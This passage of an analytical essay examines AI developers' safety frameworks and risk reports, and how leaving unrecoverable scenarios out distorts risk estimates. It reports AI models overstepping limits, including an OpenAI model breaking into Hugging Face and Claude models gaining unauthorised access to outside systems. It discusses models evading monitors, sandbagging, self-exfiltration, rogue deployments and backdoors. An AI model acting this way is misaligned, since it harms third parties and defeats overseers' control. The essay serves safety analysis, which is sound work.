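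A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that people monitoring its behaviour and written reasoning cannot reliably tell whether it is evading their control. OpenAI's examples include a model that gathers resources while others are trying to stop it.

OpenAI attaches no safeguard to this tier. Under its general rule for all systemic risks, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also says the tiers remain exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

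The general rule fits Tier 3 badly because deployment usually means giving a model to customers, and a model this capable might do harm while still inside the company. OpenAI says that it may approve further development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it might withhold approval otherwise. It doesn't say what would then happen to a model that is already running.

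OpenAI also relies on monitoring to find out whether it needs more safeguards, and its incident plan begins when an incident is detected, for example by an automated monitor, a user or a journalist. If the model is good at concealment, the plan may start late or never. OpenAI's habit of assuming the worst when it can't rule out a capability is a better approach. If it treated the model's behaviour the same way, it could not call the risk of a Tier 3 model acceptable just because its monitors had seen nothing wrong.

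Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a similar gap. It proposed automated monitoring while a model's reasoning could still be inspected, and treated defences for models beyond that point as a subject of active research. Admitting that nobody has a solution is better than inventing one, but the framework left open whether the company would build such a model before the research succeeded.

This may soon become a practical question. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to, though it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Occasional evasion under instruction is well short of Tier 3, and the overview doesn't place Astra in any loss-of-control tier. Still, the ability that defines the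 upper tiers had grown since the previous model.

Monitoring also fails when it is not running. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the production safeguards it had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it.

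OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which helps explain why a company might want to limit what it monitors. The break-in shows that such a limit depends on the company knowing in advance which models are dangerous.

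### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

A company with no safeguard against a scenario can still decide not to build the model, and Anthropic used to promise something close to this. It described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. If it could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If even those were impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected it would rarely need to go that far.

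Anthropic gave up the unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

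Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

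These promises don't cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic delays while it is ahead, the delay ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, whether or not it has contained the risk.

Readers noticed this, and in version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4 it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the promises don't cover. This statement of intent is worth having, but every company is free to pause, and Anthropic could keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing.

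Whether the collective action argument justifies the change depends on how a pause would affect the risk from other developers. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. If one developer stops and the others carry on unchanged, it falls to about 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the other two developers' risk from 2% to more than about 3% each. A pause might do that, for example by removing the best safety researchers from the frontier, but Anthropic would need evidence for an effect of that size. The policy describes how a pause could raise the risk from others but doesn't estimate by how much.

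Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. The reports must also cover, for each threat model, the risk that remains after mitigation. An unrecoverable scenario can therefore stay in the risk estimate even though Anthropic no longer promises to stop because of it.

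OpenAI also has an exception for careless competitors, but its conditions are stricter. It says it may relax its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic loosened its commitment without waiting for such a release.

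### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level sounds absolute. The company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it did. Astra tested the rule in the summer of 2026.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its systems. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller-scale training continued, and that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold,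 because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI released Astra two days later, judging that the new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, but the halt was not complete. Some Astra training continued throughout August under stricter controls, when OpenAI already suspected that the model was Critical. The wording allows this if OpenAI had by then specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it had.

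The case is also limited evidence about unrecoverable scenarios, because OpenAI paused over problems it knew how to work on, such as weak isolation between its systems and the internet, and resumed once it thought it had fixed them. Nobody has yet seen what an AI company does when a valuable model has a dangerous capability and no fix is expected. Meta's promise to stop when a risk "cannot be mitigated" was written for that situation, and the competitive pressure that Anthropic describes would be greatest then.

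### Safe enough by what standard?

Critics of these documents complain more about a lack of standards than about missing scenarios. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, says the 2025 version is clearly better than the original and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the post still calls the framework "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment, because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

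The newer texts only partly resolve this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number for either. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", admits that companies may disagree about what counts as one, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, went further than the company's existing rules. It argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

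*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the comparison from December 2025, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from safety-critical industries and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that copied every good practice from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. These grades are for documents, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The most common failings bear directly on unrecoverable scenarios. Companies rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified which capabilities would make them pause, or searched systematically for risks they had not thought of.

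The 2026 texts do little about the first of these failings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a reader can't check whether a scenario is unlikely enough to accept. OpenAI's Critical thresholds for pausing are fairly specific, while Anthropic's policy on pausing has become less firm.

Anthropic may even have weakened its search for unknown risks. Under version 2.2 of its safety framework, to show that a model was below a capability threshold, Anthropic also had to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model with a substantial amount of risk. Under version 3.4, it must list the threat models it assesses and explain how it chose them, but it no longer has to argue that the list is complete. Irreversible harm is nevertheless prominent in version 3.4, where one of the four thresholds concerns AI systems whose sabotage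 could permanently raise the risk of a global catastrophe by a large amount. Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, and it concedes that it can't guarantee protection against models that may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

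## Do published AI safety cases and risk reports leave them out?

Most unrecoverable scenarios appear in the risk reports that Anthropic's safety framework requires, but usually without a number. Anthropic mainly argues that the worst scenario very probably doesn't exist. If it does, Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), at 186 pages, is the most detailed example. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic assesses three threat models: misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment comes closest to a safety case, because Anthropic writes the risk as a sum and defends the terms with eight numbered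 claims.

### How Anthropic adds up the harm

Anthropic wants to know how much catastrophic harm misaligned computations in these models would cause, on average, after people have prevented what they can. A computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Anthropic splits the total into three parts:

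*total harm = harm by covered pathways + harm by uncovered pathways + harm from engineered misalignment*

There are eight covered pathways to catastrophe. In two of them, a model could undermine safety research by quietly holding back effort (known as sandbagging) or by sabotaging particular projects. In another two, it could help a future misaligned model by putting backdoors in code or poisoning training data. A model could also copy itself out of the company and run independently, or keep running inside the company without permission. In the last two, it could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

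Uncovered pathways are all the other ways naturally arising misalignment could cause catastrophic harm. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system introduced it on purpose.

Anthropic then divides the covered harm by the kind of misalignment behind it. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it likely exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it affects a broad range of inputs and should show up in training or testing, or context-dependent, which means that it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

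*harm = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents*

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share nobody prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm | Low, taken together with the chance | Low |

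The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these steps accounting identities, which are true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the terms. Nobody can measure most of them yet. The sum still lets a reader look up where a scenario belongs and see what Anthropic has put there. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic has entered nothing under expected harm, so its argument depends on the other two factors.

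### Misalignment that is everywhere and unnoticed

If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance, then 40% of the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment would still happen. That would be tolerable only if such misalignment were extremely rare. Nearly all the reassurance therefore has to come from Anthropic's claim that it is "very unlikely", for which the company gives four arguments:

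- Earlier Claude models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it. This makes it "unlikely".
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was not subtle. This makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training of these particular models would probably not have produced it without any sign during training. This also makes it "somewhat unlikely".
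- Anthropic's alignment assessment would probably have found it. This makes it "unlikely".

None of these arguments is enough on its own to support "very unlikely". Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is legitimate, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the initial probability that a model is pervasively misaligned is 20%, and each of four arguments rests on evidence that is four times as likely if the model is sound. If the arguments are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If all four rest on the same evidence in different forms, it falls only to about 6%.

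Anthropic's arguments depend heavily on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they do. A model that could do these things well might also do badly in the tests on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false, and lists stronger covert capabilities and greater awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

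The same assumption affects the chance of preventing the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. Suppose also that the chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment is 5% if they do and 0.1% if they don't. The overall chance of such misalignment is then about 0.6%. But if it exists, the chance that the models also have strong covert capabilities is no longer 10% but about 85%. Anthropic should therefore judge its defences mainly by how they would perform against a model that can hide. (These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever good concealment makes unnoticed misalignment more likely.)

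thezvi reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly: if pervasive misalignment exists, it has gone undetected, so Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it. That goes a little too far, because some defences work without anyone suspecting the model. Staff can restrict what every model may reach, for example, including the ones they trust. But defences that depend on noticing bad behaviour would be weakest in exactly this scenario.

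### When a single success is enough

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and staff would notice at least one and could then deal with the problem. This argument is reasonable for threats that people can reverse. If monitoring had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten.

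The first attempt would still go unnoticed four times out of five. This matters mainly when people can't undo the damage later, so Anthropic separately claims that it is "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from irreversible threats. It considers two pathways most relevant: a model's escape from the company and a persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop either one before it caused catastrophic harm.

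thezvi accepts that Anthropic would probably detect an internal deployment large enough to meet its definition, but is not convinced that the company can reliably prevent escapes. thezvi also sees no reason to presume that the consequences would be mild if Model 2 got out. Part of the disagreement is about when recovery stops being possible. Others might still contain an escaped model, but Anthropic could not control that effort, so its own plan largely ends at the escape. Before then, much depends on the security of the model weights, which thezvi describes as still at ASL-3, the level whose exclusion of many insiders Anthropic wrote into its 2025 framework.

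The claim about irreversible threats covers only known and context-dependent misalignment in models that Anthropic's staff are using. An irreversible act by a pervasively misaligned model falls under only the general claim that harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", although such an act combines everything that makes recovery hard.

### Off the list and outside the sum

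The term for uncovered pathways is a catch-all, so the estimate can include scenarios that nobody has listed. Anthropic deserves credit for adding it. Its February 2026 report had a section on "Other pathways" after the eight main ones, and in August these other pathways became a term in the sum.

Anthropic rates this term low because it looked hard for ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe and believes the eight pathways cover the important ones. thezvi objects that preparing for eight known dangers tells Anthropic little about how it would cope with an unexpected one. Anthropic had the eight pathways in mind when it designed its defences, so doing well against them is weaker evidence than doing well on a held-out test set, whose examples nobody used during design. The objection shows that good defences on the listed pathways are weak evidence about the rest, but not that the uncovered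 risk is high.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a scenario that most companies had not discussed. A few misaligned instances of a model might influence others during deployment, perhaps through shared memory or by tampering with code. Redwood Research exempts only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos from this criticism. The scenario weakens safety arguments that rely on tests before deployment, because misalignment that was rare during testing could become common afterwards.

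Anthropic also rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, arguing that planting a backdoor undetected would be difficult and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. In reply, thezvi makes the fair point that somebody might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

The sum leaves out other scenarios. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, and these don't belong under uncovered pathways either, because every term counts only harm from misaligned computations. This is a limitation. In thezvi's view, most of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. A gradual loss of control could also add nothing to the sum, because the AI systems that take over the decisions may all work as intended.

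Anthropic also puts future models out of scope. It considers how today's models could make later ones misaligned, such as by poisoning their training data, but not the misalignment that later models might develop for other reasons. This is a sensible limit for a dated assessment. But many unrecoverable scenarios involve systems more capable than today's, so a "low" rating for July's models should not be read as a forecast for later ones.

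Anthropic reviews a new model before its staff begin to use it. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the full assessment, and most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, Anthropic began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. The short review matters a lot for unrecoverable scenarios because it may be the last formal check before one could begin inside the company.

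### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated this kind of risk since 2025, when its pilot report put the risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended the argument to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic (2025) offered stronger reassurance about extended harmful plans than about one-off actions. This difference matters for recovery because a single action can be enough to cause a catastrophe when nobody can undo the result.

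*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a six-month pilot that drew on hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways. Bowman also said that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Even then, the reassurance depended on oversight as well as on the models being weak or well behaved.

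By February 2026, Anthropic was publishing a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, with eight pathways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low".

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain and chose the higher rating out of caution.

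The incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four cases. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in August in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. A wider search, starting from about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as bad or worse.

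The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. So when Anthropic rated the risk as very low in February, one of its models had already got into somebody else's system without the company knowing. The models were running in a test environment without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products, so the incidents don't show that monitoring of ordinary internal use would fail in the same way. But several of Anthropic's claims rely on it noticing serious misbehaviour, and in this case it took months to notice.

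Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. This supports its claim about covert capabilities but is less reassuring about detection, because concealed behaviour would presumably have been harder to find.

The new rating also makes more sense arithmetically. thezvi points out that Anthropic could hardly call the total "very low" when it rates engineered misalignment, one part of the total, as "low". A sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its terms. Anthropic might mean something slightly different by "low" in each place, but it doesn't define the word, so outsiders can't tell.

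### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment and R&D parts of the August report separately. The two reviews differed greatly in how much the reviewers could see.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Because they worked only from the report, they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. This limited how well they could test the claim that Anthropic would notice serious misalignment.

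METR had much better access for the part on automated R&D, including extensive non-public data. Anthropic's threshold for this part is AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic treats this as an early warning. Its main fear is a later stage in which AI improves AI so quickly that a year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in effective scale, or far more.

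Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the February version of the section, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion and had neglected acceleration short of full automation.

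The disagreement in November is narrow, because both sides think the immediate danger was low. But an early warning is only useful if people agree that it has been triggered. If runaway research can't be stopped once it starts, a dispute over the warning could use up the time the warning was meant to provide.

### Rogue agents at four companies

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It examined whether the AI agents these companies were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

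Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR also asked how robust a rogue deployment could be against different levels of security and monitoring, which is close to asking whether the company could recover from one. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This reassurance depends on the limits of the agents' abilities. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to grow substantially within months, so its assessment from March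 2026 is poor evidence about models from the end of that year.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and that companies could redact or anonymise that information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final public report, which METR regards as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

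URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-written summary of METR's text, lists the indirect undermining of human control as out of scope, which bears directly on unrecoverable scenarios. A rogue deployment challenges control directly, because agents are running without authorisation. Indirect undermining would presumably include cases where authorised systems weaken people's ability to direct them, or where people come to depend on AI too heavily to overrule it. Such cases are difficult to assess by looking for means, motive and opportunity, because there may be no culprit. METR discloses this exclusion, and its conclusion about rogue deployments does not cover loss of control in general.

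### A dissenter and several vetoes

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines concern the decision to start or continue a training run rather than the risk from finished models. OpenAI divides them into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes their requirements in detail.

The technical part covers training that discourages misalignment, isolation of the systems where models run, and real-time monitoring. Monitors should catch as many instances as possible of known types of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. This protects well against slow responses, but not against misbehaviour that no monitor was built to recognise.

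The operational part does more to address dangers that the training team might have missed. Another employee must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report that includes an independent risk assessment. The training team must respond. This resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose, except that the critic works for the company. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

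A veto suits unrecoverable scenarios because the company doesn't have to wait for a majority to become worried. The staff must also have a plan to pause all affected training at once if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors need enough access to check it. These arrangements could stop a training run even if nobody knew how to make it safe. They still depend on at least one senior leader being willing to stop an expensive project, or on auditors finding something that compels the company to act.

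卜's account doesn't require a total risk figure. The dissenter has to assess the risk, but could do so in words instead of numbers. OpenAI's description of a safety case as a set of "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" doesn't imply that a total is needed either. Without that requirement, a reviewer might veto a run because of a danger that nobody can quantify, which is an advantage. But reviewers could also approve a series of runs, each with a small chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, without anyone adding up the chances.

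### Plans, estimates and words

Anthropic's August report shows how differently a company can treat scenarios that might all be beyond its power to reverse.

| Scenario | In the plan? | In the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from the company | Yes, mainly up to the escape | Yes, in words |
| Pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Only through general defences | Yes, in words, but with no rating for the harm |
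| Misalignment that does harm by an unlisted route | Only through general defences | Yes, as a catch-all term rated "low" |
| Runaway automated research | Yes, though Anthropic has yet to complete some of the mitigations | Low for the July models; no agreed likelihood for a later stage |
| Gradual loss of control without misalignment | No plan in the part on misalignment | Outside the misalignment sum |
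| Misalignment that arises in a future model | Only in part | No, unless a current model causes it |

Some of the plans are also promises to make a plan later. For backdoors that would help future misaligned models, Anthropic says that "such mitigation should be possible" and that it would invest what was necessary if required. thezvi asks what would count as "required" and requests an if-then commitment. The request is reasonable because a backdoor might already be in place by the time Anthropic decides it needs the defence.

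Describing the risk from unrecoverable scenarios in words is better than leaving the scenarios out. A reader of Anthropic's report can find the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient and dispute it, as thezvi did. But nobody can add "low" to "very low" or compare the result with a limit. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues offer illustrative limits that are far apart, and Anthropic's "low" might satisfy both, one or neither. METR and Anthropic agree that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low in July, but their estimates could still differ by a factor of a hundred unless they mean the same thing by "low".

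## How does leaving a scenario out change the risk estimate?

Leaving a scenario out of a risk estimate makes the total too low by the amount of risk that scenario carries. Even an unlikely scenario can easily be the largest part of the remaining risk if no safeguard addresses it, because safeguards make the covered risks small too. AI companies mostly rate these risks in words, so all the AI probabilities below are illustrative. They show how an omission distorts an estimate and should not be read as estimates of the actual danger from AI.

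The calculation uses the law of total probability. An analyst divides the future into cases that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility, multiplies the chance of each case by the chance of catastrophe in that case, and adds up the results. For one AI model over one year, the cases could be that a dangerous event begins which safeguards might stop, that an unrecoverable event begins, or that neither happens. (A year with both counts as unrecoverable.) Then:

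*P(catastrophe) = P(recoverable event) × P(safeguards fail) + P(unrecoverable event) × 1 + P(neither) × 0*

The 1 follows from the definition of an unrecoverable event, which nothing stops once it has begun. The 0 depends on the assumption that the first two cases include every route to catastrophe.

Suppose recoverable events have a 4% chance of beginning and safeguards stop 95% of them. The risk from these events is 4% × 5%, or 0.2%. Adding a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable event brings the total to 0.7%. A developer that reported only the 0.2% would understate the total by a factor of 3.5, even if its analysis of recoverable events were correct. Recoverable events contribute less than a third of the total risk in this example, although they are eight times as likely to begin.

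Adding probabilities also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If a recoverable event that gets past the safeguards kills 10,000 people and an unrecoverable one kills a million, the covered risk amounts to 20 expected deaths and the omitted risk to 5,000. The developer would have left out more than 99% of the expected deaths.

### Better safeguards and a worse estimate

If the developer then improves its safeguards to stop 99% of recoverable events, the covered risk falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, but the total falls only from 0.7% to 0.54%. Even perfect safeguards would leave a total risk of 0.5%. The developer could truthfully report an 80% cut in the risk it measures, although the total had fallen by less than a quarter.

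The reported figure has also become less accurate. The total risk used to be 3.5 times the reported figure and is now 13.5 times. This happens whenever a developer gets better at handling the scenarios on its list and makes no progress on the others, so its risk estimates can keep falling for a long time while the total risk hardly changes.

Error bars on the covered risk don't account for an omitted scenario. NRC guidance distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs (parameter uncertainty), uncertainty about whether it is the right model, and uncertainty about whether anything is missing (completeness uncertainty). If the developer isn't sure whether its safeguards stop 90% or 98% of recoverable events, it might report a covered risk of between 0.08% and 0.4%. Adding the omitted 0.5% gives a total of between 0.58% and 0.9%, which doesn't overlap with the reported range.

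The NRC is concerned with how such uncertainty affects the comparison with a limit on acceptable risk. Under a limit of 0.3%, the reported risk of 0.2% would pass, but the total of 0.7% would fail. Improving the existing safeguards could not bring the total under the limit, because the risk from the unrecoverable event alone exceeds it. The developer would have to make that event less likely to begin, or not go ahead.

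### Which decisions the omission can change

Leaving out a scenario does not change every decision. Suppose a team is choosing between the safeguard that stops 95% of recoverable events and the one that stops 99%, and neither affects the unrecoverable event. The second is better by 0.16 percentage points, whether the team compares covered risk (0.04% against 0.2%) or total risk (0.54% against 0.7%). The omitted 0.5% is the same for both safeguards, so the team can rank them without knowing it. Much everyday safety work is probably like this. For example, a team comparing two filters for questions about dangerous pathogens does not need to estimate the chance of a takeover by a superintelligence.

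The omitted risk stops cancelling when it differs between the options, as it may when a company decides whether or when to release a model:

| Option | Covered risk | Omitted risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Wait | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Delaying a new model's release might raise the risk from the scenarios the estimate covers, because customers keep using an older model with weaker safeguards. It might lower the risk from the omitted scenarios, because researchers get time to check whether the new model is hiding its aims. If the drop is larger than the rise, a board that saw only the covered risk would release the model now, even though waiting would reduce the total risk.

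The ranking reverses because waiting cuts the omitted risk by 0.4 points and adds only 0.1 points to the covered risk. Any cut in the omitted risk of more than 0.1 points would also reverse it. The board therefore only needs to know whether waiting would cut the omitted risk by more than 0.1 points, which may be easier to judge than how large that risk is.

Leaving out a scenario can also make waiting look safer than it is. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone may let careless competitors set the pace. If that is right, waiting could raise the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe from another developer's model, which an estimate covering only the company's own model would miss. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't favour either release or delay.

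A safeguard can shift risk from the scenarios an estimate covers to those it omits. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider representation engineering, which finds the patterns inside a model associated with concepts such as honesty and then alters them. They worry that training a model this way may teach it to deceive more effectively. If such training cut the covered risk from 0.2% to 0.04% but raised the omitted risk of unnoticed, unrecoverable misalignment from 0.5% to 0.7%, the reported risk would fall fivefold while the total rose from 0.7% to 0.74%.

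### When safeguards fail together

So far the chance that the safeguards fail has been a single number, but a developer usually has several layers of defence and has to work out how likely they are to fail together. If each of three layers fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%).

Independence is a strong assumption. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several safeguards at once. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, gives a simple formula for two barriers:

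*P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂*

Here *c* is the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers, and *q₁* and *q₂* are the chances that each fails when there is no common cause. For three layers, the formula multiplies in a third *q*. If one event has a 2% chance of defeating all three layers, they fail together 2% + 98% × 0.1% of the time, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

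A fourth layer that also fails 10% of the time, and is open to the same common cause, would only reduce the chance of joint failure to 2.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce the chance of joint failure to 1.1% without a new layer. The developer should therefore focus on finding out what its safeguards have in common.

Safeguards that look very different may still depend on the same thing, which can make the dependence hard to see. The LHC has several ways to detect a fault in its particle beam, including electrical measurements, the beam's position and the particles it loses. As Sakharov points out, these systems may all rely on the same equipment to get rid of the beam. If that equipment fails, having several ways to detect the fault adds no protection.

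For AI, the most worrying common cause is a model that can hide what it is doing. Such a model could appear to respond to training, pass its tests and evade its monitors. Anthropic's decomposition of misalignment risk depends heavily on its claim that current models can't do this well.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses more systematically. They note that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same conditions. They then checked seven methods for making AI systems pursue the intended aims against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three cheapest methods, which train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could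 fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging a piece of work was not much easier than doing it.

Other combinations looked better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and that representation engineering could make up for several of debate's weaknesses. But both could fail if a model behaved well in training and differently in new situations.

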